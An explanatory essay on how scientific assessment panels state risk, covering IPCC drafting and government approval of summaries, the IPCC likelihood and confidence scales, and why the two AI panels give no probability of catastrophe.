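# How international scientific panels judge the risks of AI, and why they publish no probability of catastrophe

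## What a scientific assessment panel is and what kinds of risk judgement it can make

A scientific assessment is a structured review, written for governments, in which appointed experts set out what published research shows on a question, how certain the findings are and where researchers disagree. Since the 1980s, governments have relied on such reviews for problems that are technically complicated and politically contested, first ozone depletion and later climate change and biodiversity loss. Since 2023 they have also set up two panels on artificial intelligence (AI). The harms these panels examine include possible catastrophes, such as a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

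*Overview*, a chapter on environmental assessments by Farrell, Jäger and VanDeveer, uses "assessment" to mean the entire social process by which experts organise and evaluate knowledge for a decision, including the printed report. *Scientific assessments* (Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt, 2017) traces the modern form to the 1985 ozone assessment, which prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. It recommends a process in which experts first settle the questions with the people who will use the answers. Teams from a range of disciplines and regions then write successive drafts, which are reviewed by independent specialists and afterwards by anyone with an interest. The teams distinguish between what is known and agreed, what is only partly known, and what is speculation, so that political argument can concentrate on what science has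 not settled.

### The four panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses climate research in cycles of five to seven years. Delegates of 195 governments then approve, line by line, the short Summary for Policymakers at the front of each assessment (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024).

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does similar work on nature and the benefits people get from it. Its member governments help set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC, according to Pouget and colleagues.

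The International AI Safety Report grew out of the UK government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts but have no power to approve them.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report that July. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the UN does not review or approve its findings.

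### How an assessment differs from its neighbours

Assessment panels judge results that other people have published, and they generally produce no new data. A research paper, by contrast, reports a new result, usually from one team. According to Kowarsch (2014), an assessment goes beyond an ordinary literature review by identifying how much confidence each finding deserves and pointing out what it could imply for policy debates.

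A regulator may read the same evidence as a scientific panel, but must then decide whether a drug may go on sale or a dam needs strengthening. Panels don't make these decisions. Their findings are meant to be policy-relevant and not policy-prescriptive, meaning they inform decisions without recommending any.

Forecasting tournaments produce numbers that people can later check against events, which assessments often do not. The organisers ask many forecasters for the probability of a precisely worded event, combine the answers and score them when the date arrives. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. The best FrontierMath score had already reached 88% in 2026, according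 to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Forecasters do not have to agree, because the organisers take a median, whereas the members of an assessment panel have to put their names to a common text.

AI companies also publish their own risk documents. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. Each framework describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The company also sets the threshold of risk at which it would hold a model back, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no standardised evaluation or external verification of these thresholds.

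### Five ways to state a risk

After a panel has weighed the evidence on a danger, it has to choose how to word its judgement. Suppose a river runs past a town behind a levee, and a panel of hydrologists has to tell the town council how serious the danger of a flood is. The table lists the forms its judgement could take, in order of how much each commits the panel to, starting with the least.

| Form of judgement | The flood sentence |
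|---|---|
| Cannot be ruled out | We cannot rule out that the river will top the levee by 2050. |
| Confidence rating | The river will top the levee by 2050 (medium confidence). |
| Likelihood word | The river is likely (66–100%) to top the levee by 2050. |
| Conditional probability | If the levee stays at its present height, the probability that the river will top it by 2050 is 80%. |
| Headline figure | The probability that the river will top the levee by 2050 is 70%. |

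A panel that says "we cannot rule out" an event is saying only that its probability is above zero. One reader could take the phrase to mean one chance in ten thousand and another nine in ten, and no later event could prove the panel wrong. The phrase can still lead people to act. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards after testing, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

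A confidence rating describes how much evidence supports a statement, how good that evidence is and how far experts agree. This is different from a probability, though readers easily confuse the two. Someone about to roll a fair die can be extremely confident that the chance of a six is only one in six. "Medium confidence" in the flood sentence means that the studies are middling in number or quality, or that the hydrologists partly disagree, and it can't be converted into a percentage.

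In the IPCC's usage, each likelihood word stands for a range of probabilities. If a panel tells a council that a flood is "likely", the panel thinks the probability is at least about two in three. The range is wide enough that a hydrologist who would have said 70% and a colleague who would have said 95% can agree to the same sentence. A panel may add a confidence rating to a likelihood word, because an outcome can look probable on thin evidence.

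A conditional probability is a panel's estimate of how likely an outcome is under conditions the panel has specified. Climate projections work in much this way. The National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a US review of assessments of global environmental change, notes that scientists projecting future climate have taken human behaviour as given, in the form of emissions scenarios.

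To give a probability without an "if", the panel also needs a probability for the condition. Suppose a levee one metre higher would cut the chance of a flood from 80% to 30%, and the panel sees a 20% chance that the council will pay for it. The overall chance of a flood is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Hydrologists can defend the 80% and the 30% from their science, but the 20% is a guess about local politics, and councillors may prove it wrong by voting for the higher levee once they read the report.

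All five sentences depend partly on expert judgement, the last much more than the first. Outsiders can check that judgement only if the panel shows its reasoning. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy*, a working paper from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), lists expert judgement that is not transparent enough among the most common weaknesses of assessments.

### What makes a catastrophe probability well defined

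"AI catastrophe" is a much vaguer event than a river topping the levee, which anyone standing there can see. Researchers, policymakers and company leaders often quote a number called p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as a subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. There is no standard method for calculating it, and "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Two people who give estimates of 5% and 30% may therefore disagree only about what "doom" means.

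*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a usable probability estimate must specify: the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. The event's size must be included, since a disaster that kills a million people is far easier to imagine than one that kills everybody. The paper also distinguishes a catastrophe from its effect on humanity's long-term future. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and humanity would fail to recover from it in one case out of five, the probability of permanent ruin by that route is 2%. Ruin could also happen without a catastrophe, if gradual changes to institutions permanently deprived people of meaningful control. An estimate for catastrophe therefore cannot be used as an estimate for existential risk, or vice versa.

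The same danger can have very different probabilities depending on the period considered. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines its catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and treats it as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the probability over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A constant hazard of 0.01 a month gives a probability of about 1% over one month, 11% over a year (H = 0.12) and 70% over ten years (H = 1.2).

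Conditions do similar damage when people leave them out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its figure from four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, people fare well only if the AI is both well aligned (it pursues the goals they intended) and corrigible (it lets them correct it), and p₃ and p₄ stand for the ways in which this can fail. The result is

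p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, p(doom) comes to about 18%. Someone with the same beliefs would say 22% if they took the arrival of transformative AI for granted, and 44% if they assumed a takeover. Published figures also depend on such conditions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* borrows a 75% probability of losing control from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That figure applies to a "full-speed takeoff", a period in which AI capabilities climb with nobody slowing them down, and is not a forecast for a calendar year.

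The probability of catastrophe could be defined as the probability that AI systems that nobody can shut down will cause at least ten million deaths between 2027 and 2037 if governments keep today's safety rules. With a definition this specific, people who disagree about the probability know they are discussing the same event, though they may not have the evidence to estimate it.

### Why it matters who gives the figure

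A researcher who announces a p(doom) speaks only for themselves. A company that announced one would be judging its own product, and companies mostly design their own safety tests as well. Scholes and colleagues give three conditions for a successful assessment that explain how an official panel differs. Legitimacy means that a body with a mandate to act requested the assessment and that the process was fair. Saliency means that the experts answered the questions decision-makers actually had. Credibility means that the experts met scientific standards.

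An assessment needs more than expertise to influence governments. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, and its technical quality was high, but they worked largely apart from the national governments they were writing for, and those governments mostly ignored the result. Scholes and colleagues argue that disregarding an assessment becomes politically risky when the authorities have commissioned it and helped to frame its questions. The National Academies credit past assessments with putting neglected problems on the political agenda and with settling scientific disputes that had deadlocked a policy debate. If a panel set up by governments published a probability of AI catastrophe, it could plausibly put that risk on the political agenda, because officials would find the figure harder to dismiss than one professor's estimate of 10%.

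An official panel can still be inaccurate. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute findings when policymakers help draft them, especially when assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The two AI panels should face less of this pressure because neither needs government delegates to approve its text.

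Both AI panels warn of catastrophe, but neither gives a probability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Yet Bengio and colleagues explain that governments started the International AI Safety Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks.

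## How the IPCC writes a finding and governments approve it, from 1988 to today

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC, which completed assessment reports in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. Volunteer authors are now writing the seventh. The first of the IPCC's three working groups covers the physical science of the climate, the second covers the effects of climate change and how people adapt to them, and the third covers mitigation, or limiting emissions. Each group produces a full report with its own Summary for Policymakers, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three. This history comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), one of a series by reporters who sit in on the IPCC's closed sessions.

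### From outline to final draft

The IPCC's rulebook for preparing reports, IPCC (2018), describes the procedure step by step. Governments adopted it in 1999 and amended it seven times up to 2013. Governments contribute mainly at the start and end of a report, and scientists do most of the work in between.

A report begins with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. Governments and observer organisations, such as universities and campaign groups that the IPCC has admitted to its sessions, nominate people for the meeting. The Bureau, a group of climate experts whom governments elect for one assessment cycle, chooses among the nominees. The Panel, which is the plenary of member governments, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The finished chapters must keep to that plan, so governments settle what the report will cover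 before the Bureau picks its authors.

Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, but the Bureau members responsible for the working group make the selection. They may also choose people nobody nominated, whose publications they know. The selection should cover the range of scientific views, include both newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and balance men and women. The rules also ask for at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The lead authors can then bring in further contributors on their own authority.

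The authors write a first draft from published research, most of it peer-reviewed, and must point out competing views with significant scientific support. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft, and each government submits a single set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who monitor how the authors handle the comments and may not be authors or reviewers of that chapter. After the report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online, so anyone can trace how a sentence changed.

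### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse the parts of a report at three levels: approval, adoption and acceptance. Their delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They adopt the longer text of the Synthesis Report through a lighter procedure, going section by section, roughly a page at a time. They accept the full chapters without negotiating the wording, agreeing only that the text gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject. The cover of a working group's full report must state that the group has accepted it "but not approved in detail".

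Before an approval session, governments send written comments on the draft summary and the authors revise it. Delegates and authors then meet in person and work through it sentence by sentence. The rules allow five to seven working days for a synthesis summary of five to ten pages and the longer report it summarizes. Once a working group approves its summary, the full Panel can record disagreements but cannot alter the text, because every government could have attended the working group's session.

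IPCC (2024), a fact sheet on the procedure, describes endorsement as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it. Delegates can ask the authors to reword, expand, move or delete anything in the summary, and the authors can refuse a change that conflicts with the chapters. Under the formal rules, the summary must be consistent with the full report, and the session should consult the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, to make sure that it is. Accounts of the sessions describe the authors as having more power than these rules give them. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* says authors "can veto any text that they consider to be inaccurate", and Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* also says the authors decide whether a proposed amendment is scientifically correct.

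This veto protects a summary against false statements but not against omissions. Every line needs the consensus of the governments present, so a delegation that holds out against an accurate sentence can force the authors to soften or drop it. The sentence may stay in a chapter, where far fewer people will see it. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the sessions, explains that delegates fight over the summary because its sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations.

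Approval of the summary can also affect the chapters. After governments accept a chapter, its authors may change its substance only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

Late changes of this sort caused a public row after the 1995 assessment. At a session in Madrid, delegates argued at length over how strongly to state that people were changing the climate, with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisting. They settled on the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." The disputed word "discernible" means only that scientists can detect the influence, whatever its size. After the session, the scientists revised the underlying chapter, and the physicist Frederick Seitz accused them of tampering with a text that governments had already accepted. The scientists replied that they were answering review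 comments and had followed the IPCC's rules.

### How the carbon budget got into the 2013 summary

The carbon budget is a finding that outsiders can trace from the research literature to the approved text. Global temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Any limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the budget is the amount people can still emit before reaching that limit.

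According to *Changing climate change*, a study that draws on interviews with participants, proponents of the idea behind the finding could bring it into Chapter 12 of the physical science report, and from there into the draft summary, once it had become established in journals. The chapter's authors had heard through review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the emphasis on cumulative emissions, so they took care to back up every sentence.

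Governments met to approve the summary in September 2013. Large developing countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Some critics objected that a figure showing the nearly straight line between carbon dioxide and temperature ignored other greenhouse gases. There was also a political worry, since a fixed total raises the question of who may emit what remains. According to reports from the meeting, delegates approved the carbon budget last.

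The finding and the figure both survived, although several powerful governments had objected to the finding and every line needed consensus. It probably helped that the IPCC authors had expected the objections and could point to published evidence for each sentence. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words in the draft sent to governments to 275 in the final version. The added words may be qualifications, so the longer passage is not necessarily stronger.

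### What went missing in 2014

The mitigation summary fared worse a few months later. Its draft had figures showing greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or by income. Mach and colleagues found that three of these figures and ten separate panels were removed during approval, though nobody had shown the data to be wrong. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015, and a chart of emissions by income group clearly bears on which countries should cut most. The full report, which governments accept without negotiating its wording, kept its analysis of emissions by country group.

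Mach and colleagues also counted words in other politically sensitive passages of the fifth assessment, which the IPCC published in 2013 and 2014.

| Passage | Summary | Words in the draft for governments | Words in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts | 113 | 259 |
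| Box on "dangerous" climate change | Impacts | 445 | 593 |
| Ethics and approaches to mitigation | Mitigation | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation | 677 | 233 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change | Synthesis | 156 | 0 |

Both boxes presented findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits countries to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. In one session, delegates discussed the box at length and approved an expanded version. In another, they failed to agree and the box was dropped. The topic alone can't explain the difference, which Mach and colleagues attribute partly to how the scientists chairing the session handled it.

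### What approval usually does to a summary

Losses on this scale are unusual. Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final texts of all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments and found that every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%. For six of them, the ratio of words deleted to words added was between 0.07 and 0.17. The ratio was 0.47 for the 2007 impacts summary and 0.33 for the 2014 mitigation summary, and participants remember both of those sessions as unusually tense. The tension may have caused the deletions. The authors may also have rewritten those drafts so heavily beforehand that delegates arrived unprepared and the mood soured.

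For the 2014 summary on impacts, the team assigned up to two purposes to each of the 886 changes made after the draft went to governments. Authors had made 598 of the changes before the session, largely in answer to written comments, and only 288 came out of the session. The earlier changes were mostly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes in the session, up from 6% before it, and the share for adding examples also rose.

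The team's category "degree of qualification" comes closest to the charge of watering down. It accounted for 34 of the 576 purposes in the session, or 6%, about the same share as in the authors' earlier revisions. That is some evidence that delegates did not spend the session attaching caveats. But the count does not separate changes that weakened findings from changes that strengthened them, and a government could do a lot of damage with a few changes.

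Another weakness of the study is that the researchers were partly assessing their own work. They chose this summary because they knew it best, and Christopher Field, one of the four, had co-chaired the working group that wrote it. Field later told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval process was "a little jewel". The classification of purposes also comes from a session that went fairly well, and the team did not repeat it for the mitigation summary, where the losses were greatest. The word counts for all eight summaries are less open to the objection about self-assessment because they involve little judgement.

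A lead author of the health chapter did worry about the effect on clarity. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on that author's experience, suggests that after several rounds of criticism authors may avoid clear statements altogether. But Mach and colleagues found that half the summaries became easier to read between draft and approval and half became harder, on a standard measure based on word and sentence length. By several other measures, the summaries were as readable as those of World Bank reports and the US National Climate Assessment, though their wording was more abstract.

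### The charge of dilution and the reply to it

Critics of government approval often point to the most recent Synthesis Report, approved in March 2023. The draft summary took much of its text, often word for word, from reports that governments had already endorsed. Delegates still had to agree on which of those findings mattered most, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). This let them influence the emphasis even where the science was no longer in dispute.

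EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* argues that big emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, used the session to weaken the message. In one of its examples, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out. A single objection can therefore block a plain statement. But because Finland had proposed the line, the example doesn't show that anyone removed a finding from the scientists' draft.

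Defenders of approval reply that a government which has agreed to every sentence cannot easily disown any of them. The chapter *Governmental Approval* collects several versions of this argument. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told governments in 2009 that because they had approved the report, they had "full ownership of its contents". Field and Vicente Barros, who had also served on the Bureau, wrote that approval sessions create shared ownership of the science, which makes the reports more influential. Researchers have called the effect a "perceived binding force". In a climate negotiation, a delegate who disputes an approved finding has to explain why their own government accepted it.

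This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it here is mostly testimony from people who helped to run the IPCC. Even if the reply is right, part of the charge still holds. Governments are willing to endorse the text because they could keep out what they would not accept, and the more politically damaging a sentence is, the stronger their reason to keep it out. A single figure for the probability of a catastrophe would be easy to oppose, since a delegation could object to the number, the definition of the event or the policies that the estimate assumed.

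### The seventh assessment has no timetable

Since 2024 governments have been using a different power, which lets them delay a report without disputing its text. The rules require the Panel to agree on a work plan, including the schedule and budget, and this too takes consensus, so a single government can hold it up.

The argument is about the global stocktake, a formal review under the Paris Agreement of the world's progress on climate change. The second one ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Many governments want all three working group reports out by then, but others want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come afterwards. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest of the second group, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a few countries were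 delaying science that could save lives.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for Third World Network, a group of non-governmental organisations, presents the case for waiting. The Bureau selected the authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline leaves them less than three years. Opponents of the deadline also say that fitting the science to a political calendar would politicise it. In Addis Ababa, delegates reduced the possible timetables to four.

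| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would get all three reports out before the summit. But Bomzan notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and that under every option only the physical science report would be out by then. The other two could at best inform the political talks that follow.

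Delegates chose none of the four, and so failed to agree a timetable for the sixth meeting in a row, after Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. The Hangzhou session in early 2025 had closed more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Before Lima the organisers had offered a compromise with longer deadlines, but neither side changed its position, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports that once-routine matters had also become controversial.

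Governments have even argued over the minutes of their meetings. In Bangkok in March 2026, Germany and France objected that the draft records of earlier sessions did not name the countries that had spoken. Saudi Arabia opposed giving the number of countries on each side. India argued that, since the IPCC works by consensus, it makes no difference how many countries speak for or against a position. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Panel put off approving the records of three sessions. The Bulletin's reports are therefore an important source for outsiders who want to know which government opposed which sentence.

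By October the dispute over the timetable had spread to the budget, and some countries rejected proposals that seemed to favour one timetable over another. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the funds it had. Governments met again online in the first days of December and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Governments put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so if he was right, the countries that wanted a later date will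 get one.

The December meeting also raised doubts about who takes part in a consensus. Consensus requires only that nobody at the meeting objects, so it doesn't mean that all 195 IPCC member governments agree. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its December *Q&A* (2026), that fewer than ten African countries managed to join. Delegates from 106 member countries had attended the Bangkok meeting.

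### The United States leaves

The United States has decided to stop taking part in the IPCC altogether. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It orders federal agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 bodies, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IISD's *US withdraws from 65 international organizations, UN agencies* reports that the IPCC and IPBES are among them.

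The IPCC's rules count every member state of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization as a member, so in practice the memorandum withdraws American delegates and money. In March 2026 Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told governments that the IPCC had already been spending more than it received for several years. American scientists can still work on the reports, because observer organisations may nominate authors without any government's help and the Bureau had chosen the authors of the seventh assessment before Trump signed the memorandum.

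The US withdrawal counts against the claim that approval binds governments to the science. The United States took part in the line-by-line negotiation of the 2023 synthesis summary, and less than three years later a new administration ordered its officials to leave the IPCC. If American delegates stay away from the approval sessions for the seventh assessment, they will be unable to block a sentence, and their government will not have agreed to any of the text.

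## How the IPCC came to state probabilities, and where it refused

Many of the sentences that delegates argue over contain words such as "likely" or "very likely". The IPCC began defining these words as ranges of probability in 2001. In its first two assessments, authors used "probable", "possible" or "almost certain" as they saw fit, and the same word could mean different things in different chapters.

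In 1990 the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its range was 1.5–4.5°C, with a best estimate of 2.5°C, but it gave no probability that the true value lay inside that range. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged this in a history of its own assessments. A US report had given the same range in 1979, and the IPCC repeated it in 1995.

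### The first common scale

Two climate researchers wrote common rules for the third assessment, published in 2001. In *Uncertainties in the IPCC TAR*, Moss and Schneider (2000) pointed out that readers supply their own probabilities when a report gives none. An economist who wants to calculate the best climate policy, for example, has to assign a probability to each possible outcome. Moss and Schneider thought it more rational for the scientists who knew the subject to provide these probabilities.

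They defined the probability of an event as how strongly authors and reviewers believe it will happen, given the available observations, models and theory. This is the Bayesian view, in which people start from a belief and revise it as evidence arrives. Some scientists preferred the frequentist view, which derives a probability from how often something happens in repeated trials. But the 21st century will happen only once, so a strict frequentist could say little about its climate.

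Several of the rules were meant to counter known errors of judgement. Authors were to fix the ends of a range before choosing a best estimate, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They also had to write a "traceable account" of how they reached each major estimate. They were not to average rival schools of thought into one figure, because Moss and Schneider wanted readers to see such splits. In an earlier survey of climate sensitivity, for example, 15 of 16 scientists gave broadly similar average estimates, while one gave a radically different answer.

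They also warned against statements too vague to be wrong. Anyone could have at least medium confidence that "warming could alter biodiversity", because it doesn't specify how much warming, or whether biodiversity would rise or fall.

The confidence scale had numbers attached, so "high confidence" meant a 67–95% chance that a finding was correct. The physical scientists mostly used a second set of words for likelihood, which Albritton, Allen and colleagues (2001) defined in a footnote to *Summary for Policymakers*. The two scales overlapped, and the working groups never settled on using them in the same way. In the 2007 assessment, the physical science group relied mainly on likelihood and the impacts group mainly on confidence. The mitigation group used neither, describing only the amount of evidence and how far experts agreed.

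### What went wrong in 2007

The 2007 impacts report contained a claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. An expert reviewer had noticed that, according to the next sentence of the draft, 100,000 square kilometres of ice would remain in 2035. Another had pointed to research that found some glaciers in the region growing, but the authors made no changes in response to either comment. India's government asked them to support the claim with a reference or delete it from the draft summary, and they removed the passage from the summary.

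After the error became a scandal, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, examined how the IPCC worked. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) found that IPCC authors had given "high confidence" to claims with little evidence behind them. One was that climate change could cut yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries by up to 50% by 2020, which rested on a few unpublished studies. The words "up to" arguably made the claim certain to be true, since a fall of 1% would satisfy it. Other findings specified no date or climate scenario, such as the high-confidence projection that health risks from heatwaves would increase in Central and Eastern Europe.

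The council concluded that authors should give a probability only if the outcome is well defined, there is enough evidence, and they explain where the number came from. They should not use a confidence rating as a probability for a vague claim.

### The rules since 2010

The IPCC rewrote its guidance that year. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) kept the confidence and likelihood scales but removed the numbers from the confidence scale. It also made the likelihood ranges overlap, as the 2007 assessment had done.

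| Term | Meaning in the 2001 summary | Meaning since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | more than 99% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | not used | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | not used | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% (then "medium likelihood") | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
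| Extremely unlikely | not used | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% | 0–1% |

In 2001, calling an outcome "likely" also meant that it was not "very likely". Since the change, "likely" has set only a minimum probability, so the categories overlap. The InterAcademy Council noted that overlap can be confusing, because an event with a 55% chance is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

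Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. To choose one, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula converts a pair of ratings into a level. The grid below shows what authors may report for each combination.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
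| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Only the two ratings themselves | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

Whether authors may give a likelihood also depends on what they know about the quantity. If nobody can measure it, or if they barely understand the process that determines it, they describe only the evidence and agreement. If they know only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they add a confidence rating where they can. If they can give a range for the quantity, they may attach a likelihood to the range. For a single event, they give a likelihood if they can determine one and their confidence in it is high or very high.

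Mastrandrea and colleagues accept expert judgement, including a formal survey of experts, as a basis for a likelihood, so statistics are not required. But they forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". They also remind authors that a rare outcome can matter a great deal if it is severe or irreversible, and encourage them to give numbers for such outcomes when possible. This advice is in tension with the requirement of high confidence, because scientists often understand the worst outcomes least.

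### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The most famous use of these words is about whether people are warming the climate. In 1990 the IPCC wrote only that humankind was "capable of" raising the average temperature. By 1995 researchers had compared the observed pattern of warming across regions, seasons and heights in the atmosphere with the pattern models predicted from greenhouse gases and sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight. The two were similar enough to justify the cautious phrase "discernible human influence", which delegates fought over in Madrid.

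In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. By then it had several more years of measurements, and it found it very likely that the 1990s had been the warmest decade since 1861. Tree rings and other natural records suggested that no other century in the past thousand years had warmed as much as the 20th. Models that included only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes, did not reproduce the warming of recent decades.

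In 2007 the IPCC raised its judgement to "very likely". Mongabay's *IPCC Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explained this as a move from a probability above 66% to one above 90%. By then more modelling groups had repeated the experiments, and scientists had detected human influence in the oceans, on individual continents and in temperature extremes. In 2013 the IPCC judged it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Longer records and better models had let it estimate how much warming people had caused since 1951, and the estimate was about as large as the total observed warming.

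In *Human Influence on the Climate System*, Eyring, Gillett and colleagues (2021) estimated that humans caused 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8–1.3°C. The observed warming was 0.9–1.2°C, and natural influences contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. The lower atmosphere had warmed while the stratosphere above it had cooled, which the IPCC cites as further evidence that human activity is responsible. After combining evidence from the air, oceans, ice and land, Eyring and colleagues called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed them.

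"Unequivocal" is not on the likelihood scale, but the 2010 guidance lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. According to Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021), the IPCC had already used the word in 2007 for the warming, though not for its cause. Delegates still argued over the headline in 2021. Carbon Brief's comparison of the 2013 and 2021 summaries reports that Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed wording that several European and Caribbean governments supported, until Saudi Arabia accepted a compromise.

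The claim changed along with the word, so the sequence does not show one probability rising from about two in three to certainty. In 1995 the IPCC said that people had some detectable effect, and in 2001 and 2007 it said that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. The 2021 headline does not mention a share. When Eyring and colleagues asked whether greenhouse gases had caused more than half of the warming of the lower atmosphere since 1979, they answered "very likely".

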